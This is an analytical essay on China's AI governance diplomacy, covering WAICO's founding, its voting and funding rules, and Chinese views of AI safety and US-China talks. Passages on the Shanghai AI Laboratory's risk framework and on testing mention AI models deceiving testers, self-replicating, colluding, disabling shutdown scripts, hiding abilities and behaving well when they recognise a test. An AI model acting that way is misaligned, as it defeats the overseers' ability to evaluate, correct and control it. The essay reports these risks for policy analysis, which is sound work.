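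Chinese diplomats at the UN rarely connected AI with Western hegemony. There were only seven such overlaps, or eight counting every reference to the United States. Foreign Minister Wang Yi did say in September 2024 that AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony, and Fu told the Security Council that December that China opposed rules set by a few countries. But China attacks the West less often in its UN statements on AI than these two speeches suggest.

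Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that China is deliberately ambiguous. Its diplomats repeat terms such as "fairness" and "people-centred" without defining them, which lets very different governments agree and leaves China free to do as it likes at home. They also avoid discussing domestic surveillance, cross-border data flows and enforcement.

The finding about what the diplomats left out is stronger than the finding that they were vague on purpose. Counting themes cannot show why a speaker chose vague words, and diplomats of every country do so at the UN. A comparison with American, Brazilian or Indian speeches from the same years would show whether China is unusually vague. The omission of surveillance is more significant because Chinese companies have proposed surveillance standards in another UN body.

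### Xi's speech and the founders of WAICO

On 17 July 2026, a day after the signing of WAICO's founding agreement, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, the official translation of his speech, Xi (2026) asked other governments to encourage open-source AI and cooperation, keep AI secure and under human control, protect the diversity of cultures, and agree early on a global framework for governing AI. He said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance.

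Xi mentioned the danger of losing control of AI twice, if one counts his demand that it always remain under human control. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified Xi's use of 失控 ("loss of control") as his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically.

He also promised that over the next five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places, build AI application centres with six regional and international groups, and help 30 countries use an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. The training programme is small, at 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of the 134 countries in the Group of 77, the main group of developing countries at the UN.

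For a year after Li Qiang proposed WAICO, no country formally announced that it would join, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Twenty-nine then signed in Shanghai, and eight more followed on 30 and 31 July, Chinese state media reported. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists them by region:

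- **Asia:** Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Brunei, Iran and Vietnam signed later.
- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo-Brazzaville, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia. Sudan, Tanzania and Togo signed later.
- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Dominica signed later.
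- **Europe:** Belarus and Serbia. Georgia signed later.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 signatories account for nearly half of the world's land and population. China alone makes up roughly two-fifths of their combined population.

As expected, the United States, Britain, Japan and all the EU countries were absent. India's absence does more damage to WAICO's claim to represent developing countries. *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*, in the Indian magazine Outlook Business, treated India's decision to stay out as an example of the strategic choices countries now face. As of early August, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, also BRICS members, had not signed either, nor had Nigeria, Mexico or Singapore.

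Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports, citing a private conversation with a Chinese official, that Beijing plans to greatly expand WAICO's membership, mostly in the Global South.

### WAICO's charter, votes and money

WAICO is an independent organisation outside the UN system, Caixin Global (2026) reported. It deals only with civilian AI, according to an analysis of its founding agreement by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, encouraging open-source development, and aligning members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards.

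Aligning rules is the task closest to discourse power. If Kenya and Indonesia test a medical AI system differently, at least one has to change its test, or each has to recognise the other's results. The agreement doesn't settle in advance whose test should prevail.

WAICO has two main organs. The Council makes the decisions and elects a chair each year, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It can also create working groups, approve new members and admit observers. The Secretariat in Shanghai carries out the Council's decisions. In August 2026 WAICO was still choosing its leaders.

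Two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to decide anything. It first tries to reach a consensus. If that fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members "present and voting", which makes the following numbers possible:

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 |

These figures assume that nobody abstains. Magliveras gives slightly lower figures, 13 votes for an organisation with 29 members and one vote for an organisation with three, but these fall short of two-thirds of 20 and two-thirds of two.

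The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so China and two close partners could start WAICO, adopt its rules of procedure and perhaps appoint its first officials before the other signatories' parliaments had finished considering the agreement. Magliveras sees the low threshold as a way to start quickly, but warns that WAICO's future would be in doubt if few others ratified.

China would have little formal power in WAICO if all 37 countries joined. If they all voted, 25 votes would pass a proposal and 13 would block it, so China would need 12 allies to stop a proposal it opposed. At the International Monetary Fund, by contrast, the United States can block the most important decisions alone. WAICO's voting rules are the best evidence for China's claim that the organization treats its members as equals.

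Money could change that balance. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes and a special one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider members' level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can earn money from projects and accept gifts from other governments, companies and individuals, provided that the Council approves and the gifts don't distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could thus pay for a training programme that teaches officials to use its own model. The Council would decide whether that distorts WAICO's purposes, and members who want the programme have little reason to object.

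It is also unclear whether WAICO will make binding rules. Magliveras thinks it could produce binding principles or guidelines without another treaty. But three days after the signing, Xinhua told Chinese readers that WAICO was a platform for exchange and cooperation, that members could still work with anyone else, and that joining would bring no "unnecessary constraints and limits" (不必要的约束和限制) on their AI development. This promise will attract countries that want cheap technology, but it offers little to those that want protection from dangerous AI, because any safety rule has to constrain someone.

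### The charge of spreading state control

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, sees WAICO as a way to make China's methods of governing AI look normal. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Caster argued that institutions matter partly because they bring governments together, train officials and set standards. He thought WAICO's members would get used to China's approach and then promote it in more influential bodies. That approach rests on "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state decides how to control information on its territory, which Caster considers a way to escape international human rights law.

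Basu, an Indian researcher at Leiden University, likewise thinks that China wants global AI rules to reflect the Communist Party's domestic norms, and that Chinese models could spread those norms abroad, as the Ugandan chatbot built on an Alibaba model partly did. Chatham House shares SCSP's suspicion of Xi's calls for human control, and names the Cyberspace Administration as one of the Party bodies that would exercise that control.

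The charter only partly supports these fears. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, which include promoting respect for human rights. Magliveras writes that the agreement also aims at "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI, wording that borrows from the American resolution of 2024. However, nobody has explained how a citizen or a member state could use either phrase against a government that abuses AI.

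The critics' mechanism is plausible, but it has hardly begun to operate. Caster called China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now. Governments also have their own reasons to control information and don't need Chinese training to do it. Basu observes that India and Indonesia, both democracies, have blocked content or shut down the internet, and that such controls have spread mainly for domestic political reasons. China's influence would be easier to see if members copied specific rules, for example if several adopted its algorithm filing system soon after their officials had studied it in China.

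Critics also tend to treat WAICO's members as more alike than they are. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa have courts and data protection laws that can restrain their governments, while Belarus and Cuba have far fewer such limits. The members could agree on cheaper computing power much more easily than on how police may use cameras. A common position on surveillance would probably have to be vague enough for Brazil to accept, so it would give Belarus little it doesn't already have.

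### The claim of broader participation

Chinese authors answer that WAICO gives a voice to countries that Western-led bodies left out. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) credits it with strengthening "the representation and voice of Global South countries", and Chen Zhimin considers equal participation an important source of legitimacy. WAICO's membership partly supports their claim. It has 13 African signatories, while Kenya was the only African member of the network of safety institutes. Guterres said in Shanghai that every nation needs a seat at the table, and WAICO may be the first organisation devoted to AI to give one to Lesotho or Dominica.

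The right to speak that Li Kaisheng described is a seat, but a country with a seat may not be able to change anything. Magliveras describes WAICO as multilateral in nature but "devised and so far executed by one state". The eight countries that signed in late July accepted a text that others had already finished, just as Li and Li complained of having to do when Western countries made the rules. The other members can outvote China as a group, but China will host the staff and has by far the strongest AI industry among them. A member that relies on Chinese models and training will hesitate to vote against China.

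Wang Yi has also said that the world has only one system and one set of rules, with the UN at its core. Founding WAICO, a separate organisation in Shanghai, does not fit easily with this. Chen Zhimin calls it a useful supplement to the UN, and it is open to all states, unlike most of the Western clubs that China criticises. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions with its partners and then take those positions to the UN. Veronika Blablová, in the collection by CEIAS, similarly thinks that it could give China a lasting group of supporters for its views at the UN. That group is still small, as the 37 signatories have only 19 per cent of the General Assembly's 193 votes.

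Blablová doubts that WAICO is mainly about norms. It seems to her to group together projects that China was already running with individual countries. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents, which fits a report cited by Chatham House that users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times.

### What developing countries have said and done

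Some leaders have welcomed China's offer. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference and said WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI, according to Xinhua. His praise is weak evidence of support, because he was a guest at the opening ceremony and Kazakhstan has a long border with China. But Kazakhstan also has a deputy prime minister responsible for AI, who signed the agreement, so its interest is more than ceremonial.

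Basu was more sceptical in May 2026, writing that developing countries used Chinese AI products and attended Chinese seminars but had not explicitly endorsed Beijing's AI diplomacy or its proposed institutions. Two months later 29 countries had signed, so part of that judgement is out of date, but the rest still seems sound. Basu wrote that many of these countries were willing to consider China's emphasis on the state and public order, but "also see value in governing AI through liberal norms and human rights safeguards". They wanted to deal with China, the EU and the United States at the same time to help their own development.

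Kenya has done this. It belongs to the network of safety institutes, where it helps write guidance on testing models. It is also a founder of WAICO, where it can ask for training and equipment. Caster's account does not fit Kenya well, because a government adopting China's model of control would have less use for the network. Nor does the Chinese account, since a government that felt shut out by the West would not be in the network.

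The United States has made China's offer look better by withdrawing from the competition. Basu notes that the Trump administration left two bodies that promoted digital rights and cyber skills, the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, and cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff. At the summit in New Delhi in February 2026, a White House adviser urged the world to use American AI "from the bottom up", starting with the chips. An African minister would see this as a sales pitch, whereas China is offering a vote in an organisation.

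Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's collection, thought China was betting that its offer would appeal to countries that can't afford the best American models and don't want to take rules from institutions they didn't build. Schaefer considered the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts to set up technology bodies, few of which had succeeded, but wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before calling it a success. The eight signatures in late July increased the number of signatories more than their range, although Vietnam and Georgia don't automatically support Beijing.

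China's treatment of its own open models may provide an early test of how much say WAICO's members have. In July, Xi asked the world to encourage open source, and WAICO is tasked with building an open-source ecosystem. Yet according to the *Financial Times*, as cited by Chatham House, Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. The agencies could have good safety reasons for a limit, and the companies also have a commercial reason, since models that anyone can copy earn little. But a limit would be an export control, the kind of measure that China lists among the risks of AI when other countries adopt it. If Beijing consulted the Council first, or changed its plans because members objected, that would be good evidence of shared power. If members learned of the decision from the news, they would have had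 no more say in it than an American chip company's customers have in US export controls.

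## Accepting the dangers while disputing who writes the rules

A government can want more say over AI rules whether it believes the dangers are invented or takes them seriously. Chinese analysts who apply discourse power to AI safety could hold either view, and which one they hold would affect what they write and do.

If they see AI safety only as a Western tool, we would expect them to deny that AI could escape human control, or to ignore the subject when they write for one another in Chinese. They would also have no reason to test Chinese models for this danger. If they object instead to who writes the rules, we would expect them to accept the danger in Chinese as well as in English, and to ask for a say in defining it, designing the tests and deciding what governments must report.

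Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the dispute is over who writes the rules for AI safety. It is less clear that accepting the dangers has required anyone to give up much.

### Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi*

Qing Yuan's essay appeared in the Party journal *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. The byline lists no post or institution, and the name may be a pen name, so the essay's authority comes mainly from the journal. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

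Qing writes that advanced AI agents seem to keep evolving and that traditional assessment methods cannot predict the limits of their abilities. Qing lists harms from 2026, including faked recordings of politicians and automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities. "More alarming still" (更令人警惕的是), Qing writes, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and they could come to threaten human survival.

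Qing uses this warning as a reason for common rules, arguing in the next sentence that such risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone. Qing does not attribute the warning to American companies or call it a foreign narrative, so Qing probably does not think the West invented the danger.

Qing cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large AI models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. Qing argues that developing countries therefore have no voice in setting agendas, are absent when others write standards, and have to adapt to the results. Qing never uses the word *huayuquan*, but this is a complaint about discourse power.

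The figures also complicate China's claim to speak for these countries. Chinese companies presumably made most of the remaining 13 per cent of models, which leaves almost none from Africa, Latin America and most of Asia. A standard that China helped to write would not necessarily suit Kenya better than an American one.

Qing also condemns certain countries for forcibly exporting "a single value standard" (单一价值标准). The essay names limits on autonomous weapons, controls on deepfakes, and the proper uses of data as the issues on which values divide governments, but does not include loss of control. Qing thus treats this gravest danger as common to everyone and disputes Western authority on questions where people's values plausibly differ.

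Qing warns that human survival is at stake, but the essay's remedies are weaker than its warning. It calls for safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, without specifying any. Because rival governments distrust each other, Qing would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. These projects might build trust, but they would do little about a model that was escaping human constraints.

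### Xue Lan and a shared test

Xue, whose article was published on 8 October, is harsher about Washington than Qing is and more practical about the danger. Xue accuses the leading powers of using talk of governance to cover a technology blockade. But Xue also argues that, now that models such as Mythos exist, the lack of mutually recognised tests, compatible standards and joint research is a problem of "survival" (生存问题), not an academic one.

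Xue reconciles the two claims by criticising how the testing bodies are organised, not the tests themselves. The international network of safety institutes excludes China, and India is preparing a separate safety network for the Global South. Xue wants WAICO's first working groups to deal with the most serious shared dangers, including loss of control.

Xue also takes Dario Amodei's September essay at face value, as a sign of growing concern about losing control of frontier models. *Global Times* had read the same essay as a plan to hold China back. Xue overstates it slightly, since Amodei wanted to slow development but opposed a general pause, but this makes the American warning sound more serious.

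### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has gone further than either author by setting limits that testers can apply. According to SCSP, its frontier risk framework uses "yellow lines" and "red lines" and draws on a principle the laboratory calls the "AI-45° Law". Under this principle, developers should make safety keep pace with capability, following the 45-degree line on a graph of the two. Nobody has a common unit for measuring both, so in practice the framework relies on separate lines for each danger.

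A yellow line is an early warning. A red line marks a level of risk that the laboratory considers intolerable. Together they create three zones:

- **Green:** Developers may release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** They need stronger safeguards and should restrict its use.
- **Red:** They should suspend development, release or both.

In July 2025 the laboratory published results for Chinese and American models in a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The report covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The last four concern AI that acts against the wishes of the people running it.

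No model had crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and some reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) were also in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons. Developers have since replaced those models with much more capable ones, so the results are now better evidence of the laboratory's priorities than of current danger.

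The researchers looked for loss of control in Chinese models and proposed a result that would halt a Chinese company's work, which they would not have done if they thought the danger was only a Western device. They also accepted much of the Western method of tying stricter safeguards to dangerous capabilities, which American companies had been setting out in published policies since 2023. The laboratory gained the ability to set the thresholds itself, which is the kind of say in defining safety norms that Qing and Xue want for China.

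The framework is voluntary, however, and in 2025 it did not require anyone to stop anything. SCSP judges that China's frontier-risk researchers have far less authority than its security and industrial agencies. It also thinks Chinese developers worry more about breaking rules on politically sensitive content than about crossing a future capability threshold. The security ministry's list of six AI risks is consistent with that assessment, since it has no category for loss of control. The list is the best evidence that parts of the Chinese state ignore the danger, but a ministry responsible for catching spies could omit loss of control without believing that the West invented it.

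### Chinese signatures on international statements

Chinese scientists have signed some of the starkest warnings about AI. In May 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2024 Zhang and the computer scientist Andrew Yao met Western scientists in Beijing. They signed the resulting statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, or deceive its makers.

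These scientists helped write the Beijing text, so they could accept the danger while also helping to define it. But they signed as individuals, and their signatures did not commit the Chinese government or their universities.

Company signatures could mean more, because companies control the models. SCSP notes that Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish them before the Paris summit, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Neither Zhipu nor the French company Mistral published such a framework by the deadline, so Zhipu's failure is poor evidence of a specifically Chinese reluctance.

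Zhipu was willing to sign a pledge in Seoul, so at least one Chinese company did not insist on a Chinese text. Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge coordinated by an industry alliance. A company that would sign a Chinese pledge but not a similar foreign one would fit the authorship hypothesis very well.

### Why rivals might cooperate on some dangers

Qi, the Peking University scholar who wrote that power and culture affect how governments rank risks, also has a theory of when governments will cooperate. In this theory, cooperation depends on how much harm a risk could do and how easily anyone can identify it before the harm occurs.

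| | High risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to identify** | Joint prevention, even between rivals | Open cooperation |
| **Hard to identify** | Competition or confrontation | Cautious separation |

Qi's example of joint prevention is AI in nuclear command. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden stressed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, even though their governments were competing over military AI in general. Both governments could see what might go wrong. Autonomous weapons are also dangerous, but their failures arise from complicated battlefield interactions, so each side doubts the other's intentions and arms itself.

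Loss of control is harder to classify. Testers can see a model disable its shutdown script during a test, but they may see no sign of danger if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test. In the second case, by Qi's reasoning, governments would be more likely to compete than to cooperate, however seriously they took the danger.

Better tests could therefore give American and Chinese testers a common threat to work on, if both could use them to detect deception reliably. This supports Xue's emphasis on tests and is a reason for China to accept a good test even when an American wrote it.

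### The September 2026 summit

The Washington summit produced the sort of arrangement Qi's theory predicts. Shortly before Xi arrived, officials discussed AI during trade consultations that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Sing Tao Daily reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted an emergency hotline and a common understanding of the main risks, including out-of-control agents. Trump was less ambitious, writing that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

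During the visit of 23–25 September, the two governments agreed on:

- a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI
- a communication channel for AI incidents

Neither China nor the United States agreed to slow down. They did decide to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Americans expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026", according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

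Xi said that AI must remain under "human control", while Trump spoke of "super intelligence". CBS News reported the White House's claim that both leaders had adopted Trump's term, but the claim had little effect in Beijing. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later, which Xiong reproduced, Xi still spoke of AI. The account mentioned "super intelligence" only among the areas where Trump wanted more cooperation, after farm products and energy.

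Washington failed this small test of discourse power, since a country that can set the terms gets others to use them even in its absence. Xi's phrase did somewhat better, because Bessent promised in November to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. But American officials had their own tradition of insisting on human judgement in the use of weapons, so Bessent may not have taken the idea from Xi.

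Beijing was also using the phrase "human control" before the summit. Qi quotes it from the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which came out before the first AI Safety Summit and almost three years before Amodei's essay.

### What followed the summit

Beijing was publicly enthusiastic about the dialogue with the US, calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

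Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, was more specific in early October. Its article, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue should discuss"), drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators and with Jerry McNerney, a California state senator. It proposed three subjects:

1. **Definitions:** Which situations count as a "major risk", and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control?
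2. **Reporting:** Which incidents must each government report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what happens if it doesn't?
3. **Participation:** How can China take a full part in the discussion, and how can more countries make themselves heard?

This closely matches what the authorship hypothesis predicts. The writers assumed that models could escape control and asked for China to help decide what that means. They also wanted consequences for governments that failed to report, which would bind Beijing too. The account approvingly reported McNerney's suggestion that California could move first if Washington was slow, although California wrote its own safety law without Chinese involvement.

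By mid-November, officials had publicly settled few of these details. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents with its models. But nobody had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne reported that Bessent described their agreement on military AI in an interview afterwards. In the same interview, he called some Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers were using them, and argued that an American lead was the best defence. He said competition would not affect the military agreement.

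Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November session of the AI dialogue. Officials may have counted the Shenzhen meeting, which Bessent had expected to advance the dialogue, as that session. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese media group Caixin, was still proposing that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would take the two governments from warning each other about accidents to setting common duties, where it matters much more who writes the rules.

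### A map of the Chinese positions

Few Chinese authors treat warnings about AI danger purely as a pretext. Li Yuhua comes close by comparing a joint slowdown to the feast at Hongmen, but that argument works whether or not the danger is real, because a real danger can also be used to set a trap. The *Global Times* editorial on Amodei used Cold War language but still accepted that rapid progress could lead to a loss of control.

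Qing, Xue, the writers at 玉渊谭天 and Wei Liang of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology all accept the danger but contest the rules. They disagree about where to contest them. Qing relies on the UN and WAICO, while Xue doubts the UN's ability to act and expects agreement between the United States and China to be the foundation. Xue, evidently writing before the September summit, expected the dialogue to start with a system for sharing information about the risks of frontier models. The incident channel that the two presidents agreed on is roughly such a system. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, attributed the same position to Beijing as a whole and thought it wanted an equal seat when countries set AI standards.

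Others take part in processes that foreigners started. Zhipu did so in Seoul, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin did so as scientists, and the China AI Safety and Development Association represents China in meetings abroad. Taking part can bring influence, as the Beijing statement includes wording from Chinese scientists. But Yao and Zhang may just have been worried, and Zhipu may have wanted foreign customers. Only the association seems to exist largely to give China a voice.

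Chinese authors who argue that suspicion itself harms China are much harder to find. Qi comes closest, warning that when rivals judge a hidden risk differently, their precautions can lead to misjudgement, deeper mistrust and friction. Some of that harm would fall on China. But Qi does not single out Chinese suspicion, and blames American restrictions for much of the present tension. Qing likewise regrets that distrust has blocked joint risk assessments, and blames the countries that impose export controls.

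Some Chinese experts may well think Beijing has been too suspicious. Saying so in print would mean criticising the official explanation of why cooperation fails, so the lack of published criticism is weak evidence that few of them hold this view.

### Whether accepting the risk is itself a bid for discourse power

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that Beijing is worried. A country that denies the danger has no claim to help define it, so Beijing may be issuing official warnings only to gain that role. Xue partly supports this view by describing China's offer of safety governance as "reverse supply" (反向供给), a strategic choice of timing that fills a gap while others cut back. Xue considers this timing a key reason for the Chinese plan's acceptance abroad.

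The passage shows that at least one prominent adviser sees an advantage in taking safety seriously, but that doesn't mean the worry is insincere, any more than Anthropic's profits mean that Amodei's is. In the same article, Xue calls the danger a matter of survival, and most governments would be glad to gain standing from a policy they already believed in.

Public statements cannot settle whether a government is sincere, because a calculating one would publish much the same texts. The intended audience helps a little in judging sincerity. *Qiushi* explains doctrine to Party officials in Chinese, and a warning written only to impress foreigners would more naturally appear in English. But foreign analysts read the journal closely, as its editors surely know.

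Unpublished safety work is better evidence of concern about the dangers than published work, because it brings a company no prestige and its government no discourse power. According to SCSP, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without releasing the results, which suggests that somebody there wants to know whether the models are dangerous. But outsiders can't check how good the tests are or what DeepSeek does with the results.

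Chinese regulators would be even more convincing if they put safety ahead of the country's own AI targets. China's "AI+" plan aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. If regulators held back a leading Chinese model because it deceived its testers, and China missed such a target as a result, the decision would be hard to explain as diplomacy. Continuing at full speed would not prove that they were insincere, since the United States does the same and many American executives who fear AI keep building it.

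China's response to a good foreign test would also help show its priorities. Suppose the ten-member network of safety institutes published a reliable way to detect models that hide their abilities. A government concerned mainly with the danger would use it on Chinese models at once and argue about membership later, while one concerned mainly with authorship would wait for a Chinese committee to write its own version, even if that took a year.

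The incident channel could provide the most direct evidence that Beijing accepts the dangers. If a Chinese model copied itself out of a company's test environment and no foreigner noticed, reporting it would embarrass Beijing and help those in Washington who call Chinese models dangerous, so a prompt report would be hard to explain as a bid for status. For now, a lack of reports would prove nothing, because the two governments have not said publicly which incidents they have to report.
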